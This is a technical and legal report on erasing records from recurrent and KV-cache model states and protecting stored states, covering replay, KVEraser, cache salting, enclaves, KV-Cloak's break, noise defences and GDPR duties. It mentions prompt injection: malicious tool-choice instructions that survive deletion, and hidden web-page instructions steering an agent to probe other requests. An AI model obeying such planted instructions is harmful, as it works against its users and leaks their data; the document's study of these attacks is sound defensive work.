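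**An addressable memory for Gemma 3.** *Can an AI Assistant Really Forget?* (Ramesh, 2026) modifies Google's Gemma 3, an attention model, without retraining it. The modified attention layers label each stored entry with the exchange it came from. To delete an exchange, the software excludes its entries and recalculates the weights of the rest. The remaining entries don't change, although the model may have computed them with the deleted exchange in context.

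In 96 long conversations, the 4-billion-parameter model disclosed the deleted answer 15 times after such an edit, 13 times after a full rebuild and 54 times after an instruction to forget. Some disclosures are expected even after a rebuild, because the remaining text or the model's general knowledge can support the same answer. The modification worsened text prediction, measured by perplexity, by about 1.9% in this model and 11.7% in the 12-billion-parameter version.

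An auditor should not rely only on a pooled score. When Ramesh pooled the results of an attack on the edited memory across 16 records, the AUC was 0.517, close to chance. But when the attack compared edited and never-stored versions of one record at a time, the AUC was above 0.5 for every record, with a median of 0.67. Scores for different records may lie on different scales, so pooling them can hide a consistent gap. The AUC of 0.519 for masking and subtraction on Kimi Linear is also pooled across records and could hide a similar gap.

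The edit saved no time in the version Ramesh timed. It took 25.1 seconds, compared with 24.9 for rebuilding the modified model's memory and 0.7 for rebuilding the original model's. That version recalculated more weights than necessary, so avoiding the extra work might make the edit faster.

An entry that doesn't affect the output now may affect it later. *What a Deletion Certificate Covers, and Where It Expires* (Ramesh, 2026) studies the same kind of memory with three stored entries, one of which has a weight of exactly zero. Adding a fourth entry makes that weight positive. An operator therefore has to remove a deleted record's entries even if they don't affect the current output.

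**Subtraction from an additive store.** In *Kathleen Remembers*, Fountzoulas (2026) added a small additive memory to a recurrent model that reads text byte by byte. The memory held five facts. Subtracting what had been written for one fact reduced recall of that fact to 4.3%, close to the 3.8% expected by chance, while recall of the other four stayed at about 84%. In texts four times as long, recall of the erased fact was 3.1%.

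Subtraction works here because the memory calculates its keys and write gates from at most the last 16 bytes of text, without using the model's state. Once 15 bytes of text have followed the fact, later writes are the same whether or not the fact was there, so the F terms are zero. Large language models gain much of their ability from computing keys in context, and the memory in this design lacks this advantage.

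The evidence is also thin. The models had at most 3.4 million parameters. Fountzoulas, who has filed a patent application on the memory, neither compared the result with a state that had never stored the record nor ran a candidate-scoring attack. The subtraction leaves the model's ordinary recurrent layers unchanged. A later version adds decay, so an operator would also have to scale the writes before subtracting them.

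**Learned replacement entries.** *KVEraser* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trains an add-on for attention models that replaces the KV entries of a deleted passage with new ones. Later entries stay in the cache, and the replacements are meant to counteract the traces that the passage left in them. On Qwen3-8B, the method handled a simple retrieval test almost perfectly. As contexts grew from about 1,000 to 32,000 tokens, its running time rose by 29.6%, while the time for full recomputation rose 17.6-fold.

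On harder tasks, the deleted passage sometimes still affected the answer. The method failed on 94 of 822 questions about long documents, and in about half of those failures the model relied on the deleted passage. After Li and colleagues deleted malicious instructions to choose a certain tool, the model still chose that tool in 14 of 100 tests. They aimed to make the model behave as if the passage had never been there, and acknowledge that the cache still reflects it. The method handles one continuous passage and has no step for recurrent states.

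**Independent blocks.** *Memory as a Cache* (Wang and Liu, 2026) introduces SMem, a model that encodes each block of 64 tokens independently and combines the blocks only when it reads them to produce output. Removing a block therefore leaves exactly the memory that would exist if the model had never encoded that block. Deleting a block and generating a reply was 8.5 to 452 times as fast as recomputing the later entries of an ordinary attention model.

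Developers have to train SMem from scratch, and its memory grows with the text, so it loses the main advantage of a recurrent state. In tests of models with up to 1.5 billion parameters, its perplexity ranged from 4.7% better to 2.8% worse than that of a matched attention model. Its perplexity was 7% to 8% worse than that of a model with a stronger position encoding.

| Method | Reaches the never-stored state | Main drawback |
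|---|---|---|
| Replay | Yes, in every test | Takes longer for older records |
| Addressable Gemma 3 | No | Leaves traces in surviving entries and saves no time |
| Kathleen's additive store | Not tested | Only tiny models, and other layers stay unchanged |
| KVEraser | No | Only for attention models, and the passage can still influence answers |
| SMem | Yes, for whole blocks | Requires a new model, and memory grows with the text |

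For a recurrent model already in use, replay is the only one of these methods with direct evidence of exact deletion. Much of that evidence comes from Ramesh, who works alone and runs a company in this field. The central point does not depend on Ramesh's experiments, however, because Li and colleagues, and Wang and Liu, also found that later entries are influenced by earlier text. Both teams use recomputation as their reference for correct deletion.

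### Later messages that repeat the record

Replay removes only the text that the operator leaves out. If the assistant answered the woman's first message with "Since you take lithium, avoid ibuprofen", replaying that reply puts her lithium use back into the state. The never-stored state would contain it too, so a perfect match between the two states would not reveal the problem. For this reason, Ramesh deleted the assistant's reply together with the user's message in the Gemma 3 study.

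Information can also pass through intermediate messages in a session. *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind* (2026) gives the example of a model that sees only its most recent messages. Message 4 draws on message 1, and message 8 draws on message 4, so message 8 can contain information from message 1 even though the model never saw the two together. The paper counts a deletion as correct only if it removes the original message and everything derived from it.

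Deleting one record is harder when an assistant has long-term memory. In one test in *Forget the Lineage* (2026), a memory system wrote 967 new memories from 2,795 conversation turns. It created them by extracting facts, updating older ones and summarising sessions, so one private detail could appear in several places and in different words.

A keyword search will miss some of these copies. *MemCut* (2026) measured how often deleted facts could still be recovered from related entries after a cleanup. In 12 of 16 set-ups, the facts recovered most often were those that someone could work out by linking several relations. The relevant entries named the right people and companies but did not use the deletion request's wording. Similarly, a note about regular blood tests and a psychiatrist's appointment could let someone work out what the lithium message said.

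The operator could instead have the model regenerate all later replies without the record. Ramesh discusses this option but did not test it. It would replace replies that the woman has already read and perhaps acted on, and it couldn't undo emails that an agent had sent or bookings it had made.

### How to judge a deletion done

An operator can use the following procedure for a hybrid or purely recurrent model:

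1. **Decide what to delete.** List the message, any replies that repeat it, and later summaries or memories that draw on it. Search by meaning as well as by keyword, and ask the user about unclear cases.
2. **Replay the rest.** Start from the latest checkpoint before the earliest item on the list, and process the surviving text with the same model version and settings. If no such checkpoint exists, rebuild the session from the beginning.
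3. **Compare the states.** For a sample of deletions, build the never-stored state separately from the beginning. Compare the recurrent state, convolution state, KV cache, position counters and output scores. Investigate any difference larger than the one between two identical runs.
4. **Test the output.** Ask for the deleted fact in several ways. If the service shows probabilities, score the deleted value and look for results that are unusually low as well as unusually high. Compare each record with its own never-stored version before combining the results.
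5. **Check what should remain.** Ask about other facts from the session, since a damaged state can also make a model stop repeating a secret.
6. **Remove the old copies.** Delete every checkpoint, cache entry, transferred state and saved file that includes the record. Where possible, overwrite the memory instead of only freeing it.
7. **Keep a record of the deletion without its content.** Note which copies were removed, which tests were run and what they found. The deleted value should not appear in this log. *Forget the Lineage* reports that version 2.2.1 of mem0, a memory tool for AI agents, writes the old text of a deleted memory into its history table.

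If the operator can't replay the session, deleting the whole session is safer than masking one message. An operator who masks the message anyway should tell the user that the model no longer repeated the fact in tests, but that traces of it may remain in the state.

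## Protecting states that have to be kept

Replay can remove one record from a session, but the service may still have to keep the rest. If the woman returns tomorrow, the service needs either the saved state or the text to rebuild it. Each measure below stops only some observers. Researchers have tested most of them only on attention models, so their value for recurrent states is partly inferred.

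### Encryption and destroying the key

An operator can encrypt each session's saved states with a key unique to that session. If the operator stores the key elsewhere, someone who copies the file or intercepts a transfer gets only scrambled bytes. Encryption works the same way on any data, so recurrent states need no special method.

This protection ends when the session resumes. The model reads and rewrites its recurrent state at every token, and an ordinary GPU can do that only with unencrypted numbers. Anyone who can read the GPU's memory then can read the state. Luo and colleagues consider existing methods for computing directly on encrypted numbers far too slow for serving language models.

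Separate keys also make deletion easier. If the operator destroys every copy of a session's key, all the encrypted copies of that session become unreadable, including any in forgotten backups. Unencrypted copies in GPU or host memory remain. Destroying the key removes the whole session, so an operator who wants to delete only the lithium message has to replay the other messages, encrypt the resulting state with a new key and then destroy the old one.

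Yi and colleagues built VEILKV, an encryption system for KV caches. It ties each private part of a cache to its owner, its request and a key version, and checks all three before loading the data. In 493,640 tests with altered or mismatched data, VEILKV rejected the data every time before the model could use it. Such a check should also catch a fault that loads one user's saved state into another user's request, though not a mix-up that happens entirely within GPU memory.

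The time needed to protect a state depends heavily on the software. Luo and colleagues measured 3,021 milliseconds per gigabyte for AES, a standard encryption method, almost as long as the model took to compute the cache. At that speed, a Qwen3.5-2B state would take about 28 milliseconds and a Kimi K3 state about 0.7 seconds. Luo and colleagues used a simple implementation without custom GPU code, so a production system should be faster. VEILKV took 103 to 555 milliseconds to protect the cache of a prompt of up to 767 tokens, and 37 to 494 milliseconds to restore it.

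Transfers also need a closed network. vLLM's documentation advises operators to let only trusted machines reach the ports that carry KV transfers. It also warns that the server's access key leaves many other sensitive functions unprotected.

### Separate caches for separate customers

A cache salt stops customers from reusing one another's saved states. As vLLM's *Automatic Prefix Caching* explains, the server adds the salt to the hash of the first block of text. Each later hash includes the one before it, so the hashes of two customers with different salts never match, even if they send identical text. This blocks timing attacks in which a fast reply confirms a guess about another customer's text.

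Salting changes only how the server looks up a state. The stored numbers stay the same, so a salt does not protect against someone who copies the memory. It also fails if an attacker knows the salt or if the operator gives everyone the same one. Addagada (2026), in *Governing the KV Cache*, proposes computing each customer's salt from their verified identity and a secret stored only on the server. Such a salt does not protect caches that match prompts by similar meaning, because they do not look up entries by hash.

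vLLM's documentation describes salts only for KV blocks. An operator of a hybrid model should check that they also separate recurrent checkpoints by sending the same long text from two accounts with different salts and looking for a cache hit.

The documentation also promises protection "without compromising performance", but the slowdown depends on how much text customers' prompts share. In tests by Sun and Xiao on eight servers at full load, separating caches by account kept 94.5% of the throughput of a fully shared cache. *CacheSolidarity* (Pennas, Papaioannou and colleagues, 2026) reports larger losses on workloads where many users' prompts began with the same text. Its alternative lets users share the cache for that text until the reuse looks suspicious, which gave up to 70% more cache reuse and 30% lower latency than separating every user. It protected 96% of the prompts that contained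 secrets. The rest remained exposed to an attacker whose first guess was right, which is a real possibility when the secret is one of a few common drugs.

Addagada suggests applying the salt only where private text begins, so that customers can still share a service's long instructions. For an attention model with 2,000 shared tokens followed by 119 private ones, this would keep an estimated 93% of the time saved by full sharing. A hybrid with checkpoints every 528 tokens would have its last shared checkpoint at token 1,584, so it would process 535 tokens instead of 119.

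Separation by account may be too coarse. Sun and Xiao point out that hidden instructions in a web page could make an AI agent probe other requests in the same account. A separate salt for every session would prevent this, but the agent would have to reprocess its standard instructions in each session.

### Enclaves and services that keep nothing

Salts set by the server do not protect against the operator, who knows them. Verma and Servan-Schreiber (2026), in *Architecting secure prompt caching*, describe how their company, Tinfoil, tries to block its own access to customers' data. Tinfoil runs models in enclaves, which are hardware-protected areas whose memory the operator should not be able to read. But Tinfoil knows its customers' access keys, so it could still send guesses in their name and see which return quickly. To prevent this, the customer's software creates a secret, encrypts it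 so that only the enclave can read it, and sends it with each request. The enclave uses this secret to compute the salt.

Tinfoil says that customers who neither use its software nor supply their own secret get a salt based on their access key, which protects them from other customers but not from Tinfoil. It also says that it keeps cached data only in GPU memory, which loses its contents when the enclave shuts down, and that it sets no expiry time. On a quiet server, the lithium message could therefore stay in the cache for a long time.

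An enclave protects a state only while the state is inside it. Luo and colleagues warn that fast confidential services often move the KV cache to ordinary memory because it is large. *Here is a GIFT* (2026) proposes a protected area of main memory for such caches, which avoids the overhead of encrypting them. A single recurrent state is smaller and so easier to keep in the enclave, but a long session can have dozens of checkpoints. An auditor should ask where each copy goes when GPU memory fills up.

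Some services avoid storing states. Apple designed Private Cloud Compute, which handles AI requests that Apple devices pass on, to keep no user data after it replies. This leaves no user data for a thief to take later, but the server has to reprocess the whole conversation at every turn. Tinfoil added caching in July 2026 to avoid this reprocessing, and its customers had often asked for lower prices on repeated text.

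### Disguising the numbers

KV-Cloak, the scheme that Luo and colleagues developed, scrambles a KV cache with secret matrices that the server can reverse. For a block of 16 tokens, let K be the matrix with one token's key in each row. The server stores

K′ = LP(K + A)R

L and R are secret matrices that mix the rows and columns. P shuffles the rows and changes with every block. A adds large marker values that let the server undo the scrambling without storing P. The server can leave the tokens shuffled because each key encodes its own position and attention does not depend on storage order.

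With KV-Cloak in place, the attacks that Luo and colleagues tried reconstructed text no better than random strings. KV-Cloak did not change the models' scores on a knowledge test, and it took 15.4 milliseconds per gigabyte, about a two-hundredth of the time AES took.

Yi and colleagues then broke this scheme by sending one word over and over, which makes all the rows equal, so shuffling them changes nothing. Only the marker moves, so the attacker sees just 16 different results, even though there are about 21 trillion ways to shuffle 16 rows. The differences between these results reveal the secret matrices. A probe of 2,048 tokens was enough to recover all 100 sets of secrets tested.

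With the matrices known, the attack recovered every token in 3,000 real prompts across 11 models. It did not recover the order of the tokens within each block, and a language model used to restore it put only 29% of them in the right place. Even without the order, the attack picked the right password, card number or similar value from 100 candidates 97.5% of the time. The attacker needs to read the protected cache and run a prompt under the same secrets as the victim. Changing the secrets reduced recovery to 0.4%.

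**Could it work on a recurrent state?** KV-Cloak can't be copied directly, because a recurrent state has no separate rows for tokens that the server could shuffle. But the server could mix the rows and columns of the state itself by storing Dₜ = USₜR, where U and R are secret rotations. In Gated DeltaNet, whose update tridao.me sets out, this gives

Dₜ = gₜDₜ₋₁(I − βₜk′ₜk′ₜᵀ) + βₜv′ₜk′ₜᵀ

with k′ₜ = Rᵀkₜ and v′ₜ = Uvₜ. This is the original update with disguised keys and values, so the server could continue the session without ever restoring the real state. To read from it, the server would disguise the query in the same way as the keys and then undo U on the result. Suppose a token with key (1, 0) and value 4 produces the toy state (4, 0). Rotating the key to (0, 1) produces (0, 4) instead, and the rotated query still returns 4.

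Kimi Delta Attention would allow fewer rotations of the state, because a general rotation on the key side would mix channels that decay at different rates. The server could still rotate the value side, but on the key side it could do little more than reorder the channels or flip their signs.

The disguise would also be weak if the server kept the same U and R for long. Many sessions begin with instructions that an attacker may know. An attacker who also had the model's weights could compute the real state after those instructions, compare it with a stolen checkpoint from the same point and work out much of U and R. Rotations also leave some properties of the state unchanged, including its size, which a probe might learn from. Neither Luo and colleagues nor Yi and colleagues tested a disguise on recurrent states. The algebra shows only that the model would still work, so an operator should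 not rely on this method for privacy.

### Adding noise

Adding noise could make a stolen state harder to read, but it also disturbs the model. In *Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle*, Bell (2026) tested 1,536 combinations of Gaussian noise, model and layer on single vectors from attention models. A combination counted as moderately useful if the model's top choice for the next token stayed the same at least half the time, and as moderately private if an attacker identified the right text at most half the time.

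No setting met both conditions. The "empty middle" of the title is the gap between noise too weak to protect the text and noise so strong that the model's predictions are of little use. Lowering the usefulness requirement to 20% made no difference. Bell also proves that Gaussian noise with a small effect on the model always leaves some differences between vectors easy to detect. Real prompts may not differ in those ways, so the claim of an empty middle depends on the experiments, and the claim does not cover every other kind of noise.

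Bell's two main attackers ranked the defences in opposite order:

- **The retrieval attacker** compares the noisy vector with those of known candidate texts and gives less weight to directions with a lot of noise. On Mistral-7B, it identified the right text every time when the noise was concentrated in 128 directions. A simpler attacker that ignored the shape of the noise had succeeded only 7% of the time.
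- **The learned inverter** is a model trained to write out the text from the vector. On GPT-2, the concentrated noise worked best against it, cutting its accuracy 8.7-fold. Noise designed to defeat the retrieval attacker cut it only 1.4-fold. This inverter was weak to begin with, getting 7.8% of tokens right without any noise.

A defence chosen by testing it against one attacker may therefore be the worst choice against another. One type of noise, scaled to how sensitive the model is to each number, resisted both retrieval and a stronger inverter that was given a vector for every token, but only at levels that left the model's predictions of little use.

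Adding noise to a KV cache can make the model less accurate without hiding the text. Luo and colleagues added noise to the cache of Llama-3.2-1B, which reduced its score on a reading test from 0.457 to 0.258. Their tuned collision attack still recovered the text with a similarity of at least 0.97. Thomas and colleagues also report that their reconstruction attack works against several defences that use shuffling or noise.

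The closest evidence for recurrent states is the noise test by Fu and colleagues on samples from a Granite model. The noise weakened their probe, but the probe still did better than guessing. They did not measure how the same noise would affect the model's replies.

### Storing less

An operator can also choose what to keep between visits. The options differ in how directly someone can read them:

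- **The text** is readable at once by anyone who obtains it unencrypted.
- **Recent layer inputs** would probably let someone with the model's weights recover the text one token at a time. ReplaySSM keeps them alongside a full state, so it does not remove the state from memory.
- **The recurrent state alone** is the hardest to turn back into text, but a probe can still find private facts in it.

Storing a session as text is often the easiest option to protect, although text is also the most readable. A session of 1,000 tokens is about 4 kB of English text, which a server can encrypt in a fraction of a millisecond, while the state of Qwen3.5-2B takes 9 MiB. The operator can also search the text and remove a single message. Many services keep the text anyway, so storing the state as well only gives them another copy to protect.

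A system that keeps only the text must process it again when the user returns. A delay of several seconds, as in Ramesh's rebuild of a whole session, may be acceptable after a night away but not between two messages.

| Measure | Observer stopped | Cost | Evidence on recurrent models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption with a key per session | Thief of a file or transfer who lacks the key | Up to 3 seconds per gigabyte in a slow implementation | Untested in these studies, but the method works on any bytes |
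| Salt set by the server | Fellow tenant who times replies | 5.5% of throughput in one test, more if customers share long openings | None, and support for recurrent checkpoints needs checking |
| Enclave with a salt from the customer's secret | Operator, and fellow tenant who times replies | Special hardware and less sharing between users | None |
| Keeping nothing after a reply | Anyone who gains access later | Processing the conversation again at every turn | Rebuilding time measured on Kimi Linear |
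| KV-Cloak | Thief who cannot run prompts under the same secrets | 0.45% of the time needed to compute the cache | None, and it would need a new design |
| Gaussian noise | None reliably | Large loss of accuracy | One probe test, without a check of the replies |
| Keeping only encrypted text | Thief who lacks the key | Rebuilding the state when the user returns | Exact rebuilding shown in Ramesh's replay tests |

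## How data-protection law applies to a stored state

Data-protection law requires some of these safeguards, but only for personal data, so an operator needs to know whether a recurrent state is personal data. The two leading EU legal sources are a 2024 opinion on trained models and a 2025 court ruling on comments filed under codes instead of names. Neither mentions recurrent states, so applying them here is an inference, and a regulator or court could decide differently.

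### The definition and its test

Article 4(1) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, defines personal data as any information relating to an identified or identifiable natural person. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's data-protection authorities, explains both parts of this definition in its draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (July 2026). The draft was open for comment until 30 October, according to Inside Privacy's *EDPB publishes draft guidelines on anonymisation* (2026), so the final version may differ.

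Information can relate to someone through its content, its purpose or its effect on that person, even if the link isn't obvious or takes further processing to reveal. An operator therefore can't treat a state as anonymous just because it looks like meaningless numbers.

Identifying someone means telling them apart from others in a given context, which makes it possible to treat them differently. This doesn't require a name. In the EDPB's example, many people on a street wear black suits and many walk dogs, but only one does both, and that combination identifies them.

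The test covers every means of identification "reasonably likely to be used". A means is excluded if the chance of identification is insignificant in practice because the attempt would be impossible, illegal or take far too much time, money and labour. Hiring a specialist counts as a means, and the EDPB warns against assuming that a holder has no motive to identify someone. The people to consider may include rogue employees and criminals.

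The draft also offers three technical tests, which ask whether someone could isolate a person's record, link it to other data or infer facts from it. Data that passes all three is safely anonymous, while data that fails any of them needs further analysis. An attack counts against the data if its results are precise and reliable enough to distinguish a person. The EDPB considers detailed records with many dimensions generally more vulnerable, and a recurrent state has millions of dimensions.

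### What the EDPB decided about trained models

The EDPB's Opinion 28/2024, from December 2024, addresses whether a trained model is itself personal data. According to Privacy Laws & Business' *EDPB issues Opinion on use of personal data in AI models*, a model is anonymous only if it is very unlikely that anyone could either identify the people whose data went into it or extract their data by querying it. The EDPB did not accept that all models pass this test. It told authorities to decide case by case, according to Varytimidou's *Operational impacts of the EDPB's opinion on data protection in AI models*.

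The opinion concerns weights, which are fixed during training and shared by all users. A session state differs from weights, but the leakage studies include attacks that correspond to both parts of the test. Probes and inversion attacks work on the stored numbers, while output attacks query the model. An operator who tests only the replies covers only the second part and can miss facts that the state contains but the model never repeats.

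A state is also harder to call anonymous than a set of weights, because weights mix text from a vast number of people, whereas a state usually summarises one session from one account. The EDPB's opinion gives little help with the lithium message because it does not cover health data or other sensitive categories, as Mondaq's *EDPB publishes opinion on personal data processing relating to AI model development* points out.

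### Why the answer can depend on the holder

The court ruling, EDPS v SRB, arose from the 2017 rescue of the Spanish bank Banco Popular. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU body for failing banks, collected comments from former shareholders and creditors who might be owed compensation. It passed some of the comments to the consulting firm Deloitte with codes in place of names, and only the SRB could match the two. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees EU institutions, found that the SRB should have told the shareholders and creditors that it was sharing comments with Deloitte.

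A lower court annulled that decision, and the Court of Justice overturned the annulment on 4 September 2025. Jones Day's *CJEU Clarifies Scope of Personal Data in EDPS v SRB Decision* (2025) lists three holdings:

- Personal opinions necessarily relate to the people who hold them.
- Coded data is not always personal data for a recipient who lacks the key.
- The duty to inform people applies when an organisation collects their data, so the recipient's view of the data is irrelevant to it.

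The case was decided under a separate regulation for EU institutions, but that regulation and the GDPR define personal data identically, so the ruling also applies to private companies, as Baker Botts' *CJEU Clarifies Requirements and Definition of Pseudonymisation* explains. If the third holding applies to stored states, a provider has to tell users who will receive their states, even if a recipient could never identify the users.

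### One state, three holders

**The provider.** The company that runs the model knows which account the session belongs to, so the woman is already identified. The state is linked to her by content, because it summarises what she wrote, and by effect, because the service uses it to shape its replies to her. Fu and colleagues read private conditions from states, which strengthens the case that the state is her personal data. But the provider would have a weak case for denying this even if every probe had failed, because it holds the account and usually the text as well.

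Lawyers could still disagree about particular copies. A checkpoint that covers only the service's standard instructions concerns no user and is probably not personal data. But if the cache handles such checkpoints the same way as private ones, the EDPB's draft would treat the whole collection as containing personal data.

They could also disagree about a state in which the lithium message has faded. After 24 public turns, the probe was wrong about most people, and a lawyer could argue that its guesses reveal nothing about any one of them. The state would still be personal data, because the rest of the session relates to the woman. The dispute would be over whether it still contains health data, which Article 9 protects more strictly.

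Suppose a storage firm keeps an encrypted copy of a state and the provider keeps the key. None of the attacks on states would work on this copy, because they all need the unencrypted values. The EDPB would still consider the copy personal data for the firm. In its view, data that is personal for the controller, the party that decides why and how to use it, is also personal for a company that handles it on the controller's behalf. The firm is then a processor, and must itself secure the copy and report breaches to the provider.

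The EDPB derives this rule from the aims of the GDPR, since controllers could otherwise escape their duties by outsourcing. The firm's lawyer could reply that, under EDPS v SRB, what matters is what each holder can actually do, and that a firm without the key can do nothing with the state. That reply fails if the firm also rents out the GPUs on which sessions resume, because the state must be decrypted there.

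**The recipient with open weights.** This is the least certain case. A research group might receive the state without a name or account number, download the model and decide for itself what to study. The EDPB would judge the data from the group's perspective, as in its example of an independent institute that receives patient records without names.

The answer would depend heavily on what else is in the file. If the file includes the KV cache, the group could probably recover the text of the session, including any name or address in it. If it holds only the recurrent state, there is less evidence that the group could do so, because Hossain and colleagues tested the recovery of names only on short passages and small Mamba models.

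Inferred traits alone would rarely single someone out. Suppose the group knows that the state came from one of 200 employees, spread evenly between the ages of 20 and 60. An age estimate with a margin of five years either way leaves 50 of them, and knowing the person's sex leaves 25. In Fu and colleagues' test, the age estimate was within five years for fewer than half of the writers. A recovered job title could narrow the list far more than both traits together.

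The answer would also change if each new state from the woman arrived under the same code, because the group could then follow her from visit to visit without knowing her name. In a similar example, the EDPB regards people as identifiable when an advertising company recognises them by codes based on their devices.

If the group promises in a contract not to identify anyone, that promise can support technical measures under the EDPB's draft but does not count as a legal prohibition. Some lawyers doubt that the board follows its own rule. *EDPB's Google search data letter clashes with its own guidance, lawyer says* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the board accepted anonymisation backed by contracts for Google click data, although it called the data highly unique. In the letter itself, EDPB chair Talus (2026) cautioned that the measures might not be sufficient in other cases.

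A stored state that counts as anonymous today may become personal data later. The EDPB expects identification to become easier as techniques improve, so future decoders may be able to identify people from the state even if today's decoders cannot.

### The proposed change to the definition

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed narrowing the definition of personal data as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law. Under the text quoted by the National Law Review, information would not be personal for an entity that cannot identify the person, even if a later recipient could. This conflicts with the EDPB's draft, under which data becomes personal for the sender too if the sender is likely to pass it to someone who can identify the person. Under the Commission's wording, the research group could treat the woman's state as anonymous and give it to a company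 that can identify her.

In February 2026, the EDPB and EDPS (2026) urged legislators to reject the change, arguing that it went beyond the Court's case law. White reports in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* that on 21 October the member states adopted a negotiating position that keeps the existing definition. Their version instead adds wording on coded data and on when a person is identifiable, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026).

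The Council of the EU's *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026), an earlier draft from June, shows how far the member states had moved from the Commission's position. Under that draft, data that identifies nobody can become personal for both sender and recipient once the recipient has the means to identify someone.

In late October, Parliament still had to settle its position before talks could begin. The privacy group noyb's *Ranking* (2026) analysed more than 1,000 amendments that MEPs had proposed to the privacy parts of the package. Until the institutions agree on a text, the existing definition applies.

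### California's abstract digital formats

California's AB 1008, which became law on 28 September 2024 according to BillTrack50 (2024), amends the California Consumer Privacy Act's definition of personal information to address the form the data takes. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Do LLMs Contain Personal Information?* explains that, under the amendment, personal information can exist in "abstract digital formats", such as compressed or encrypted files, metadata, and AI systems capable of outputting personal information.

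An analysis by the California Senate Judiciary Committee shows that another version of the bill named the model weights of neural networks instead. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote the bill, compared language models to data compression and argued that a business could otherwise use a language model to compress personal information (Mondaq's *California legislature clarifies privacy obligations for AI models*). The industry association CCIA (2024) objected that calling an AI system a format was inaccurate and would confuse businesses and consumers.

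The compression argument fits a recurrent state better than weights, because a state is a summary of one session. A state is not an AI system by itself, and it outputs nothing until someone loads it into a model. But the formats listed in the law are examples, and a court could easily treat a state like a compressed file.

The law also requires a reasonable link to a particular consumer or household, so the format alone does not determine whether a stored state is personal information. The provider would have trouble denying that link, but the research group holding a state with no name attached could still contest it, much as in Europe.

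### The duties that would follow

If a state is personal data, the GDPR's ordinary duties apply to it:

| Duty | Article | What it would mean for a stored state |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose limit | 5(1)(b) | A state saved to continue a session may not serve an incompatible purpose, such as profiling users for advertisers |
| Storage limit | 5(1)(e) | The operator may keep it only as long as its purpose requires |
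| Security | 32 | Protection has to match the risk, and the article names encryption as one option |
| Access | 15 | The user can ask for a copy of her data |
| Erasure | 17 | The operator has to erase it without undue delay when the user has a valid ground |
| Breach notice | 33 and 34 | The regulator normally has to hear within 72 hours, and the people affected if the risk to them is high |

The storage limit is hard to reconcile with caches that keep a state until they need its space, because an operator would struggle to name a purpose that requires keeping the state that long.

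If the woman makes an access request, a file of raw numbers would be useless to her, and Article 12 requires the provider to reply in an intelligible form. If the provider still has the text of the session, giving her that text probably covers most of what the state contains. She could argue that the provider should also run probes and tell her what the state reveals. The provider could answer that it does not hold a conclusion it has never drawn, and that drawing one would create new health data. If it has already run such a probe and saved the result, she can ask for it.

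Encryption makes the most practical difference after a breach. Under Article 34, a controller doesn't have to notify the people affected if the stolen data is unintelligible to anyone without authorised access. A file encrypted with a key that the thief doesn't have would normally qualify. An unencrypted state should not, even though it contains no readable text, because a thief can train a probe on an open copy of the model and use it to extract information from the state. A software fault that loads one user's state into another user's request could also count as a breach, since the law covers accidental disclosure as well as theft.

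### Erasing a record from shared numbers

Article 17 requires the erasure of personal data but sets no technical test for whether data has been erased. Its exceptions, including one for legal claims, don't cover data that is hard to separate from other data. If the woman asks the service to delete only her lithium message, the operator cannot refuse just because the message is stored in the same numbers as the rest of the session.

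An operator that can use replay will also find it hard to argue that deletion is impossible, since replay took only seconds in Ramesh's test. An operator that has deleted the session's text to comply with the storage limit can't use replay, but it can meet the request by erasing the whole state, though the woman then can't resume the session.

Stopping the model from mentioning lithium does not ensure that no attacker can detect the fact in the stored state. These are two of the three meanings of "forgotten", and a lawyer might confuse them by arguing that stopping the mentions is enough if nobody can learn the fact from what remains, because the remainder would no longer relate to it. In Ramesh's tests, an instruction to forget left the record fully detectable, and masking combined with subtraction still left traces in the state that nobody has tried to probe.

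Article 5(2) requires the controller to demonstrate compliance, so these gaps in the evidence count against an operator who relies on suppression. An operator who uses exact replay can demonstrate compliance much more easily, but keeping old checkpoints could still undo the deletion. The EDPB notes that anonymising data while keeping the original does not help to satisfy the storage limit, and the same reasoning would apply to keeping the old state alongside a cleaned one.

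The June draft from the Council of the EU would accept suppression in a related case, where sensitive data remains in an AI system by accident, for example after training. If removing the data is impossible or would take a manifestly disproportionate effort, the developer would have to keep it out of the system's outputs and away from third parties. But the draft excludes sensitive data that someone provides to the system while using it, so this concession would not cover the lithium message.

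Article 19 also requires the operator, as controller, to tell each recipient about an erasure unless this is impossible or takes disproportionate effort. Recipients would include the storage firm, and the research group if the provider can still tell which state it sent. A&O Shearman's *EDPB publishes opinion on personal data processing relating to AI model development* notes that authorities can fine an operator that has processed data unlawfully and order it to erase the data.

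### When a court forbids deletion

A court order can override a promise to delete data. On 13 May 2025, in copyright cases brought by The New York Times and others, New York magistrate judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve the output logs that it would otherwise have deleted. The order applied even if a user had asked for deletion or a privacy law required it. OpenAI normally removed deleted chats within 30 days. Its duty to keep new logs ended on 26 September 2025, but the logs it had already set aside remained preserved.

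An American court order forbidding deletion does not automatically suspend the GDPR. The exception in Article 17 for legal obligations covers only obligations under EU or member-state law. An operator might instead rely on the exception for legal claims, but only for data that it needs to keep for that purpose. An American court could therefore forbid an operator to delete data that a European user is entitled to have deleted.

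The order concerned logs, and whether similar wording would cover a recurrent state is arguable. A plaintiff who wants to know what a model wrote has little use for a state if the text exists. The text also matters more to the user. If the lithium message had been in a preserved log, it would have remained readable even if an operator had destroyed every state that summarised it.

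## Writing a handling policy for stored states

Once an operator has found the copies, tested them and chosen protections, staff still need rules to follow. The terms that the large providers publish for cached prompts can serve as a starting point. Researchers have proposed stricter rules for the numbers that models compute from private text.

### What providers say about cached prompts

OpenAI caches key and value tensors (the arrays of numbers in a KV cache), not the tokens themselves. Anthropic's *Prompt caching* describes a similar cache held only in memory. Google writes KV data to durable storage when memory runs out, according to Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform and zero data retention*. Fireworks AI, which hosts open models, gives its terms in *Zero Data Retention*.

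| Provider | What it stores, and where | How long | Who shares a cache |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | KV tensors, encrypted, on the GPU machine | At most 24 hours | One organisation, or one user if the customer sets a key |
| Anthropic | KV representations and hashes, in memory | At least 5 minutes or 1 hour after the last use | One organisation, and on some platforms one workspace |
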